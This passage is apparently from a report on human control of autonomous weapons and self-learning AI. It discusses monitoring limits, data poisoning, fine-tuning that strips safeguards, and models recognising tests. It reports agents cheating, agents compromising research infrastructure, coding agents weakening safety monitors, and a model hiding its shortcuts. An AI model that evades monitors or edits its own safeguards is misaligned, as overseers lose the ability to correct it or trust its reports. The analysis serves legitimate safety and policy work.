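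Finally, the 3/n limit holds only if supervisors recognise every failure. If they recognise half, a record with no known failures supports a limit of 6/n, so 3,000 apparently clean missions suggest only that the failure rate is below one in 500. In general the limit is 3/(n × d), where d is the share of failures that supervisors recognise. As d approaches zero, the limit becomes useless. The guard whose robot ignores people at the back fence is in this situation, so another year with no known failures would not show that the robot is reliable.

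### How far better monitoring can close the gap

One could object that these cases show only that the monitoring was poor. A device comparing the two sensors on the 737 MAX would have exposed the false reading at once. Software can also watch every action without getting tired or bored, unlike the people whose lapses made up most of the evidence on human supervisors. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common for one language model to review another's actions, reasoning, or both. The monitor can then block a harmful action before it takes effect.

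Monitoring can be very effective. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read the agents' code approved only one of 172 cheats. If a monitor catches nine failures out of ten in time to prevent harm, a machine that fails on one mission in 1,000 does harm on only one in 10,000. For faults that people know about and can recognise quickly, better monitoring may well be the cheapest improvement.

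But catching a fault doesn't always stop it from spreading. Nearly all of those cheats were labelled "rejected" in the record, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw them there cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially if they arrived before the system had accepted a cheat. In the large networks, warnings limited cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them.

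A monitor's usefulness also depends on what its designers know. Comparing the MAX's sensors is an obvious check once you know that MCAS relies on only one of them, but anybody who knew that and understood the danger could have asked Boeing to change the program instead. The figure of nine in ten may be far too high for failures nobody imagined, because engineers would normally estimate it by testing the monitor on failures they had thought of.

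The evidence available to monitors may be getting worse, too. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effects and limits as poorly understood. In its pre-release tests of new models, the institute has tracked the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. Taylor and colleagues report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

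Research covered in Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) suggests that monitoring can fail when a model's written reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a news report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. A monitor that reads text has less to examine if less of a model's thinking appears as text.

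Engineers can also look for signs of trouble inside a model. Vaid measured the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 meant that the agent was working alone and 1 meant that someone had told it that cheating was allowed. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without the label scored 0.35. The measurement may therefore detect something like permission before the agent writes any code. But the margins of error overlap, and a difference between averages is far from a reliable alarm for a single robot on a single mission.

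Even a much better alarm could detect a fault only after it had some observable effect. Faulty software on a 737 MAX that has never had a bad sensor reading, or in a robot that has never met a funeral procession, may give a monitor nothing to detect. People can look for such faults earlier by examining the program, testing the machine in unusual conditions, and checking its training data. They then have to change the program or the training to remove any fault they find.

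## What control over programming and learning can mean for trained systems

Boeing could correct MCAS because people had written its code and other people could read it. But engineers don't choose the billions of weights in a large neural network, and they can't tell what the network will do by looking at them. If strong supervision requires people to understand everything a machine has learned, it may be impossible for most AI systems people now want to build. A government that adopted Lambert's minimum would then unintentionally ban these systems or pass a rule that nobody could follow.

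### Controlling the process or knowing the result

Control over learning could mean two things. On the process reading, people control a machine's learning if they choose its data, objectives and tests, and decide when to release it. On the knowledge reading, they control it only if they know, at least statistically, everything the machine may do as a result. Lambert didn't have to choose between these readings, because he assumed that people who control the learning also know the machine's range of behaviour.

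A trained network can pass the first and fail the second. Suppose the army replaces the depot robot with one that does not learn at the depot. Engineers have approved all 200,000 of its training photographs, decided how heavily to penalise each kind of mistake, staged 3,000 test visits and frozen the network's weights. A colonel has signed the release. But even a small black-and-white camera image, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades of grey, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of these are noise, but the rest include every image of a visitor that the robot will ever record, and nobody has checked whether it mistakes a crutch for a rifle when the sun is low.

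A frozen network should give the same answer whenever it receives the same image, as long as any random element is switched off. The engineers can therefore find out how the robot would respond to a particular visitor by showing a picture of that visitor to a copy of the network, which no officer can do with a soldier. But they can only check the pictures they think to test. Betley and colleagues chose every example of insecure code in their experiment, and the retrained model's opinions about enslaving humans still came as a surprise.

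The second premise of Lambert's argument is that people can answer for a machine only if they know what it may do, and control over the process matters because it is the usual way to find out. A colonel who followed every step without learning what the machine may do could tell a dead visitor's relatives only that the procedure had been followed.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, include requirements from both readings. They hold that people must understand how a system makes decisions and be able to correct it. They also write that there is a clear framework for accountability if people can prove they met their reasonable obligations of control at the critical stage. That may be enough for a court deciding who is liable, but it doesn't settle whether using the machine was reasonable.

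If taken literally, though, the knowledge reading demands too much, because it would rule out even most large programs written by hand. To justify using a machine, a commander needs to know what it cannot do, regardless of what it has learned, and how often it goes wrong in the conditions where it will work. The commander can know both without anyone interpreting the weights. For example, a lock that keeps the robot's gun from pointing at the road works whatever the network outputs.

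How much of this knowledge people can get depends on the system's job. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw on control theory, the engineering study of how to keep a system within set limits. In control theory, control requires a known system and sufficient feedback. A fuel injector pump works too fast for a human to supervise, but engineers routinely meet these requirements by setting out every relevant situation in advance and enforcing the limits automatically. Manheim and Homewood think such limits become impossible to design if the context changes or nothing constrains what the system may do. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea is much more like the pump than a general-purpose model is.

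The objection therefore defeats the most demanding version of strong supervision, but a less demanding version is still useful. It requires people to control the learning process closely enough to establish the machine's limits and its error rate in stated conditions. An auditor can judge each control by how much it helps to establish them.

### Approving the data and setting the objective

An auditor could ask where each part of the data came from, who labelled it, and what the developers left out. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists documenting these details as a way to make a dataset's limitations known in advance. The auditor could also check a random sample of the labels.

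A sample of the training data will reveal common mistakes but can miss rare ones that matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) showed that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes, however much clean data the models were also trained on. If a training set holds 100 million documents, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing one of the 250. The trigger in that experiment only made the models produce gibberish, but an attacker might try to plant more harmful behavior.

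An auditor who read all of a model's training data might still miss some of what the model would learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a language model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained another model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too, although no reader could have found any reference to owls in the numbers. The effect appeared when both models had started as copies of the same model, so the auditor should ask which model generated any artificial data, as well as what the data contains.

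The objective is easier to inspect, because people write it down. An auditor can ask for the rule that scored the machine's behaviour in training, and for a record of who changed it and when. This can expose decisions that nobody noticed making. Suppose the engineers penalised the sentry robot ten times as heavily for missing a rifle as for a false alarm. If p is the chance that a visitor has a rifle, the expected penalty is 10p for staying silent and 1 − p for raising the alarm. The robot therefore does best by raising the alarm whenever p is above one in eleven. That threshold may be sensible if the robot only challenges visitors, but a robot that shoots at the same threshold would fire at people who are probably unarmed.

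An engineer should not settle that number alone. Gipiškis and colleagues write that deciding whether a risk is acceptable is arguably the hardest step in safety engineering for general-purpose AI, because it requires both technical and moral judgment. They want the moral judgment to reflect what society finds acceptable, not only the views of the safety team or its managers.

The written objective still does not show what the machine has learned to do. Google's engineers accidentally penalized a model for mentioning its shortcuts, which taught it to stop mentioning them. An auditor who read only the intended objective of that training run would not have found the penalty.

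### Testing, looking inside and releasing

An auditor needs to see the tests that the machine failed. A gun that errs on average once in 1,000 trials has about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If a manufacturer trains twenty such guns and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Its certificate would look the same as that of a good gun that passed on the first attempt. The auditor should therefore ask how many versions the manufacturer tried, and keep some tests secret so that nobody can train for them.

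Testing also doesn't show how a system behaves in situations the testers did not stage. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend using experienced specialists and checklists of known risks, but accept that no step can give absolute certainty. Language models may also recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety evaluations that somebody seemed to be testing it. A good score is weaker evidence if the model might behave differently when it detects no sign of a test.

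One response is interpretability research, which examines a network's internal activity to find out how it reaches its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of the company's models. They found that when writing verse, the model often chose a rhyming word before composing the line that led up to it. They also reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

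*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether such tools help an auditor. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data succeeded, and the one that could only converse with the model failed. This is a good reason to give auditors access to both the weights and the data. But the teams knew the model was suspicious, and the researchers knew the right answer. An auditor of an ordinary model knows neither whether something is wrong nor what it would be, so an inspection that finds nothing is much less informative than one that finds a fault. In 2026 an auditor can reasonably use these methods to follow up a suspicion, but can't rely on them to reveal everything the machine has learned.

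A document should record who approved the release, what evidence they had, and the conditions in which they allowed the machine to operate. If the colonel approved the sentry robot for a fenced depot in daylight, anyone who later finds it at a night market can see from the document that the approval doesn't apply.

### Freezing, retraining and going back

Freezing the weights preserves the value of this work, because the robot in the field keeps the weights that the engineers tested. An auditor can easily confirm this with a hash, a short code computed from all the weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so if the robot's hash matches the one on the release document, its weights are the approved ones. The auditor should also ask about maps, instructions and target lists, since changing these can alter the robot's behaviour without changing its weights.

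A frozen machine does not learn from its mistakes or adapt when the world changes. A network trained on one army's uniforms will be out of date when the army changes them. Somebody will eventually want to retrain it, and the best way to keep control is to treat each revision as a new machine that needs its own approval. The auditor could ask for the new data, the reason for the change, and results from both versions on the same tests.

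Even a careful approval process is likely to let a serious fault through if it is used often enough. If one nightly revision in 100 introduces a serious fault and the army's tests catch nine such faults in ten, each approval has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting one through. Over a year of nightly revisions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 percent. With monthly revisions, it would be about 1 percent if each revision were no riskier than a nightly one. A month's learning may well carry more risk than a night's, but the army would also have more time to test each revision.

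Version records let engineers trace a fault after it appears. They should show which version each robot was running at any moment, which data went into that version and who approved it. A rollback procedure puts an earlier version back into service. The simplest way to test it is a drill in which an auditor asks the engineers to restore last month's version and reproduce its old test results.

Rolling a robot's network back to an earlier version works only if somebody has noticed the fault and knows roughly when it appeared. It may bring back an older fault that retraining had fixed, and it can't undo what the robot has already done. But it lets people limit the damage without first understanding the cause, which is valuable with networks that nobody fully understands.

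### Machines that keep changing after release

Some machines are useful only because they keep learning while in use. Stopping Matthias's lift from learning would defeat its purpose, but the company could let it learn which floors to serve first, while a separate program that never changes sends it to anyone who has waited three minutes. The company would then know roughly the longest the lift could keep the executive on the 34th floor waiting, whatever it learned.

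It is harder to set such a limit for a weapon that learns what counts as a target. A fixed program can keep the weapon inside a boundary or cap its number of shots, but to stop it from firing at civilians, the program would have to recognise them, which is the difficult part. If civilians may be inside the boundary, it seems the army has to approve what the weapon learns before the weapon acts on it.

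Stored memory makes it harder to distinguish frozen systems from learning ones. Many AI agents keep notes that they read before later tasks, so their behaviour can change while their weights stay the same. Vaid's agents learned to cheat from what they read, and a hash of their weights would have shown no change. People who want control over such an agent need to treat its notes as training data, with rules about what may go in, a record of every change, and a way to erase them. People can read the notes, unlike the weights, but an agent that works all night may write more than anyone will read.

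Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ordinary, well-meant examples also weakened the safeguards, though less. Manheim and Homewood say that a user who fine-tunes a model to reverse its safety training is circumventing a control, which they distinguish from the model never having had one. This distinction matters for blame but doesn't change the danger to people near the machine.

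Once a customer fine-tunes a model, the original maker's test results no longer describe it, so somebody has to run the tests again. The customer is usually best placed to do this, because only the customer knows both the new data and the intended use. Gipiškis and colleagues count modifications at any stage of a model's life as development. On that definition, an army that fine-tunes a purchased model for a sentry robot becomes one of the model's developers and can't simply assign responsibility to the manufacturer.

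A maker that releases a model's weights for download gives up most of its control over the model. It cannot withdraw a faulty version, prevent fine-tuning or find out who is using the model. The user gains some control, because an army that runs a model on its own computers can inspect the weights and keep the model unchanged for ten years, while one that rents a model over the internet depends on the supplier to say when it has changed. Downloadable models still have a serious drawback for strong supervision if the maker doesn't also publish the training data, because the user can control all of the model's later learning but knows very little about its earlier training.

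### When AI does the programming

Lambert's example of self-programming was the genetic algorithm. Today AI systems write ordinary software, including much of what companies use to build the next AI systems. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 filing for its stock market listing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). According to Infobae's account of the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

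Writing code is only part of building a leading model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research. In September, the company published an estimate covering both in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By this estimate, Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a human supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work measured, but did none of it fully autonomously.

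Claude also helped to produce the estimate. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. The trend is probably real, since grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent, but the exact figure is less certain.

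OpenAI instead measures how often its agents succeed at tasks that researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

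Success rates vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79 percent for watching training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Watching a training run is part of supervising a machine's learning, so AI is taking over some of the supervision as well as the programming.

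People still make the largest decisions. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. OpenAI also still had some control over learning. When it discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it was able to shut down the service it used for training and pause one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

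Below that level, people check very little of the work directly. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out. In a month, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 21,000. According to IT之家, a second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read roughly the 50 most worrying. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 would occupy more than 400 people full time. People control what the agents may do mostly by designing the software that checks their work.

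### Does reviewing machine-written code count as control?

There is a good case that people can control the programming, as Lambert's definition requires, without writing the code themselves. Programmers stopped writing most machine instructions by hand decades ago, when they began to use compilers, programs that translate readable code into those instructions. The head of a software team may write no code and still be responsible for what the team releases. The Rundown AI relays an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. The engineer could refuse, so the engineer's decision determined what the company's systems would do.

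The comparison with a compiler is weaker than it looks, because a coding agent makes many small decisions that its instructions leave open, while a compiler follows fixed rules that thousands of users have tested and doesn't decide what the program should achieve. The comparison with a team leader is closer, but a human programmer who hides a fault can be held responsible for it, and Lambert would say that Claude cannot. The leader of a team of agents should therefore have to check more than the leader of a human team.

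In practice, the reviewer may check less. If reviewing an engineer's code took one hour a day in 2024, the same scrutiny of 45 times as much code would take 45 hours a day. *AI is helping coders save time* (Hale, 2026) describes faster AI-written code as bad news for reviewers. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study failed to fix most silent defects at first, even without that kind of pressure. Manheim and Homewood warn about systems in which a human ticks a box but nobody has designed the process to use the human's judgment. A reviewer who approves a thousand changes a day may only be ticking a box.

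AI companies also face commercial pressure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads Anthropic's core business plan as getting AI to build better AI, with a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Such a company has a reason to speed up any review that slows it down.

The most serious problem arises when agents can change the safeguards. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Engineers cannot rely on automatic tests and monitors to review agents' code if the agents can also edit those tests and monitors.

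So review can count as control, but a company should have to show that its own review does. It could plant known faults in machine-written code and publish the share that reviewers find, much as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for supervisors of agents. It could also have people focus on the parts that set the machine's limits, such as the gun's lock, the stop command, the tests and the monitoring software. These may be short enough to read closely, and agents should not be allowed to change them on their own.

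Computer-checked proofs could also help. If a proof checker confirms that a short program never lets the gun point at the road, people can concentrate on whether that was the right thing to prove. OpenAI's mathematics shows why checking matters. In October 2026 the company released many AI-generated results, some with formal proofs, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Checking matters more for a gun, because a shot can't be undone.

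Outsiders also need enough access to tell which answer is right for a particular company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research and found in May that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, it thought a staff survey showed little about the overall risk. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company and interviewed about fifteen employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026).

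METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers can check only part of the reasoning behind the wider investigation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

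That reason is understandable, and METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Until such access is normal, outsiders will often have to rely partly on an AI company's own account to judge whether people control the programming and learning of its systems.

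## Whether a human must be able to intervene, and whether that suffices

Strong supervision also requires that a person be able to intervene while the machine operates. The Patriot crews and the operator in Tempe could intervene, and people still died. Some philosophers argue that a weapon doesn't need this kind of supervision if people set strict enough limits beforehand. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch worry instead that the ability to intervene is not enough when a weapon selects people as targets.

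### A torpedo that nobody can recall

Suppose a submarine commander fires a torpedo into a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships. The torpedo runs a fixed program and does not learn. It steers towards the sound of large engines, can travel 15 kilometres, and sinks when its fuel runs out after 15 minutes. Nobody can steer it, recall it or switch it off.

The torpedo fails Lambert's test because nobody supervises its piloting. Yet firing it does not seem irresponsible. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and the commander knows what the torpedo looks for, how far it can go and what it could hit within that range.

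The situation could still change during those 15 minutes. A ferry might sail into the area, for example. The commander can guard against this by checking a wider area before firing:

distance that must be clear = torpedo's range + (speed of the fastest civilian ship × running time)

If the fastest civilian ship in the region travels at 40 kilometres an hour, it covers 10 kilometres in 15 minutes. So if there are no civilian ships within 25 kilometres at launch, none can come within the torpedo's range before its fuel runs out. But for a weapon that patrolled the same waters for a day, there would have to be no civilian ships within 15 + (40 × 24), or 975, kilometres at launch.

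If a warship surrenders, no margin of distance protects its crew, because they are already inside the area. A commander can reasonably accept the small risk of a surrender within a quarter of an hour, but the risk over a day is much harder to justify.

### Wood on limits set beforehand

Wood (2026), a military ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, defends a general version of this reasoning. He objects to definitions of meaningful human control that require a person to take part in, or watch over, each attack. He quotes a 2016 Human Rights Watch statement that "humans should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Wood calls such a requirement a ban in disguise, because no unwatched weapon could meet it. He adds that it would forbid some defences that armies have used for decades, including systems that shoot down missiles without waiting for a human.

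Wood proposes several layers of limits in place of a human watcher. The hardware sets some of them. A drone carrying one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and a drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Software can also switch a drone off after an hour. The user then chooses where and when to send the drone, and what it must detect before it attacks.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine. A responsible user would therefore keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The user could also require matching readings from several sensors before it fires, or give it a list of markings and program it never to attack anything that bears one.

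Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set a weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks humans need to be in only the policy loop. In a footnote, he rules out weapons that can learn in the field, because he assumes that humans keep ultimate control over the program. He therefore disagrees with Lambert less than he first appears to. The weapon he defends is close to Lambert's weakly autonomous robot, which nobody can stop but whose programming and learning people control.

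Wood's idea of meaningful control is undemanding, however. He holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is exercising it with gross negligence. If so, showing that a weapon is under meaningful control does little to show that anyone should be allowed to use it. Wood partly accepts this, saying that his argument is not necessarily a case for unwatched weapons and that other legal and ethical principles may forbid some of them.

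Wood also assumes that users act in good faith, since rules are pointless for people who ignore them. But well-meaning users make mistakes too. An officer from a city, for example, may not know that farmers often work through the night at harvest time. Someone watching the anti-tank weapon's camera might see headlights in a wheat field and call off the attack.

This is the best reason to want an override even when the limits are good. If a watcher notices in time on only a quarter of the missions where the planners' assumptions are wrong, watching still prevents a quarter of the resulting mistakes. The limits and the watcher fail for different reasons, so having both is safer than having either alone.

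### Umbrello on planners and designers

One could reply that the person closest to an attack often has little control over it anyway. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, uses Merel Ekelhof's example of a pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Before take-off, specialists choose the target, estimate the harm to civilians and select satellite-guided bombs. The pilot flies within range, the onboard computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot authorises the release. The pilot can't see the compound or check the specialists' estimate.

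Umbrello concludes that we should look for control in the whole military organisation. He calls mission planning the "operational" level of control. At the "design" level, engineers make the weapon respond to the relevant human reasons, and somebody understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. He thinks a weapon needs control at both levels, because planners won't understand a weapon that wasn't designed well, and designers need planners to tell them which limits will matter. If a weapon has both, Umbrello considers even "full" autonomy unproblematic, though he does not advocate building such weapons.

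Umbrello agrees with Lambert that a stop button is not enough, since a commander who has one may not understand why the weapon is acting as it is. Umbrello's design level resembles Lambert's control over programming. They disagree about whether anyone needs to be able to intervene once the mission has begun.

The bombing example does not quite settle that question. If the planners learn that a bus full of children has just entered the compound, they can radio the pilot, who can turn back until the bombs fall. The pilot may judge very little alone, but still gives others a way to stop the attack. If a machine without a radio link replaced the pilot, the planners could not stop the attack after take-off.

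Umbrello admits that his approach has trouble with weapons on the ground, which often meet changing situations even inside the area their planners chose. He suggests that states consider restricting particular types of weapon, distinguishing those used on land, at sea and in the air, instead of banning autonomy as such. That would be a rough guide, because a torpedo in a busy harbour may be much more dangerous to civilians than a robot in a sealed tunnel. A better test would be how much can change between the last human decision and the end of the mission.

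### Miller on keeping an override

Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, would prohibit lethal weapons that select their own targets and that nobody can override after activation. He would accept some weapons that attack unless a human stops them, but only if a weapon that needs a human decision to fire could not do the job.

Miller argues that the laws of war call for moral judgment, and that a machine can follow only non-moral substitutes for it. A programmer might tell a weapon to shoot only at armed two-legged figures in light blue uniforms that are not close to other two-legged figures. The weapon could follow that rule perfectly without recognising innocence or mercy. What the laws require also depends on circumstances. For example, how much risk to civilians is proportionate depends partly on what is morally at stake in winning the battle. Miller therefore wants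 weapons to stay under the control of people who understand what the laws are for.

He describes three situations in which a weapon with an override might be acceptable.

| Situation | What the human can do | Miller's view |
|---|---|---|
| There is time to judge each target | Stop any attack after an informed judgment | Permissible in principle |
| A very large number of attackers arrive together | Stop the defence as a whole, but not judge each attacker | Could be justified, despite the risk of hitting an ally |
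| One attacker arrives too fast for anyone to judge, with civilians nearby | Press the button, but without time for an informed judgment | Could be justified if the attacker would otherwise kill a massive number of civilians |

The last situation is difficult for Miller's position. The operator has a button but no time to decide whether to press it, so the real decision was to switch the weapon on. The same is true of the submarine commander. If Miller can accept the defensive weapon, it is hard to see why he should prohibit the torpedo, which endangers no civilians.

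He could answer that the button is still useful after the first mistake. If a defensive gun shoots down a friendly aircraft, the operator can switch it off before it fires at another. But a torpedo explodes only once, so an override that comes too late for its first attack is useless. This suggests that an override is more useful the more attacks a weapon can make, and that it matters much more on a drone with twenty missiles than on a torpedo.

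There can be good reasons to design a weapon without an override, though Miller finds it very difficult to see why anyone would. Radio signals travel poorly through seawater, and on land an enemy may jam a control link or use its signals to find the operator. Designers can sometimes solve the problem, as with torpedoes that trail a wire through which the crew can guide them. Miller's question is therefore useful to put to any manufacturer, who should be able to explain what drawbacks an override would have had.

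Miller is more lenient than Lambert about self-learning weapons. He thinks people might keep enough control over such a weapon if, for instance, it does not update itself during a mission, has little firepower and a short range, and operates far from civilians. Lambert would also want to know who had checked what it learned between missions.

### The gap in Lambert's text

It is unclear whether Lambert would side with Wood or Miller about an unwatched weapon with fixed programming. Such a weapon does not meet Lambert's minimum for supervision, but the ban he wants "in all cases" covers only innovative armed robots.

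Right after defining his four types of robot, he acknowledges the problem, writing that law and ethics have to take into account robots that are weakly autonomous without being innovative. But he never says whether an army may use such robots.

Some passages suggest that the ability to intervene may not suffice. Lambert writes that people cannot delegate vital decisions to objects, and that lethal autonomous weapons in general and highly innovative armed robots contradict this requirement. He also rejects a future in which people fight "combatants" without faces or consciences, which seem to include any gun that no human is watching.

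Other passages in Lambert are closer to Wood's view. One of Lambert's examples of indirect supervision is confining a machine to an area of air or sea so that it cannot act where noncombatants might be present. He also asks for a responsible human "at the beginning" of any consideration that involves a risk of death. A commander who checks the sea for ferries and then fires a torpedo seems to meet that requirement.

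Lambert would not even classify the torpedo as a robot, because its owner cannot get it back. By his definition, a reusable underwater drone that fired torpedoes on its own would count as a robot. It would be odd if a navy could avoid his requirements by choosing a weapon that destroys itself, since the danger to a passing ferry might be the same.

The preface to de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's collection has the same gap. It does not oppose autonomous weapons that a human still supervises, but it does not explain what should happen to a weapon when people control its programming and nobody watches it.

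One could read Lambert's definition as a standard for good practice and his ban as a legal minimum. Unwatched weapons with fixed programs would then be bad practice but legal. This reading is consistent, but diplomats wanted to know what "significant" supervision should require of states, and a standard that states may legally ignore does little to answer that question.

It might be better to let limits set in advance replace the power to intervene when a mission is short and the limits will hold until it ends. This departs from the wording of Lambert's definition but fits his main reason for control: people can answer for a machine only if they know what it may do. The submarine commander knows this and can answer for taking the risk, as Himmelreich argued commanders generally can. If the weapon operates for longer or in a place that people can enter, the commander's knowledge goes out of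 date, and somebody needs to be able to stop the weapon.

### Weapons that select people

Lambert's definition may also be too permissive. Suppose engineers have given a gun at a border post a fixed program, so it does not learn. When it detects a person carrying a rifle within 300 metres, it waits 30 seconds and then fires unless the operator stops it. One night it kills three people while the operator watches. The operator could have intervened each time, so the gun was strongly supervised, but no human decided that any of those three people should die.

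Human Rights Watch's demand for control over individual attacks would rule this gun out. The group also cites Popes Francis and Leo, who argue that handing lethal decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity. Francis said in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended that states ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and any whose effects are too unpredictable. It would allow others only with limits on their targets, their area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies use them. It also wants humans to be able to intervene and switch them off in time. The ICRC therefore combines limits like Wood's with an override like Miller's, and adds a ban on targeting people.

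The ICRC has continued to press for human control over weapons. Its president, Spoljaric (2026), told the UN Security Council in November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control (*ICRC president*). *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026), a December post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. States had just failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, which the ICRC (2026) regretted.

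A person's status can change in a moment, which is a good practical reason to treat people differently from warships. A warship is built for war and usually remains a lawful target until it surrenders or sinks. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds put them out of the fight, and civilians lose it only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If one in twenty of the enemy soldiers in a trench is badly wounded or trying to surrender, a weapon that identifies enemy soldiers perfectly but can't recognise wounds or surrender would be wrong about one target in twenty.

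This also weakens what may be the strongest case for an anti-personnel weapon. Miller imagines trench warfare in which civilians have long since left, the weapon has little firepower, and a country is fighting for its existence. Wood's limits would protect civilians well there, but they cannot protect a soldier who was a lawful target at launch and has since dropped his rifle. Protecting him requires a person or system that can recognise the change, and at present a human with enough time is the better choice.

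The argument from dignity is harder to limit to anti-personnel weapons. A torpedo may kill 200 sailors, none of whom a human chose individually. Supporters of the ban could reply that the commander chose to sink a warship, and the crew died because they were aboard. That is a real legal distinction, but it may not mean much to the sailors' families. If it is degrading for an algorithm to select a person to kill, supporters need to explain why it is acceptable for an algorithm to select the ship that person is on.

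Requiring a human decision for every attack would not necessarily solve the problem either. Wood distinguishes weapons that extend a user's will from systems to which people hand over their will. His main example of the latter is software that recommends targets. An officer who accepts its recommendations without much thought formally decides on every strike, but exercises less judgment than a commander who spends an hour planning how to use an unwatched torpedo. Wood accepts that better design and training can help. Anyone who requires a human decision must therefore also require the time and information to make one, as Sharkey does.

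### What each side would have to show

A military that wants to use an unwatched weapon should have to show that the facts it relies on will stay true until the mission ends. For the torpedo, it could produce the radar picture and the calculation about ferries. It should also disclose how often its planners have been wrong about such facts on earlier missions. It probably couldn't show this for a drone that spends a day over a town, however carefully the drone's users had set its limits.

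People who insist on an override need evidence that operators can use it. They could run exercises in which the weapon picks a wrong target without warning, and count how often operators stop it in time. If operators stop only two wrong attacks in 100, and the control link gives an enemy a new way to jam or take over the weapon, the override may do more harm than good.

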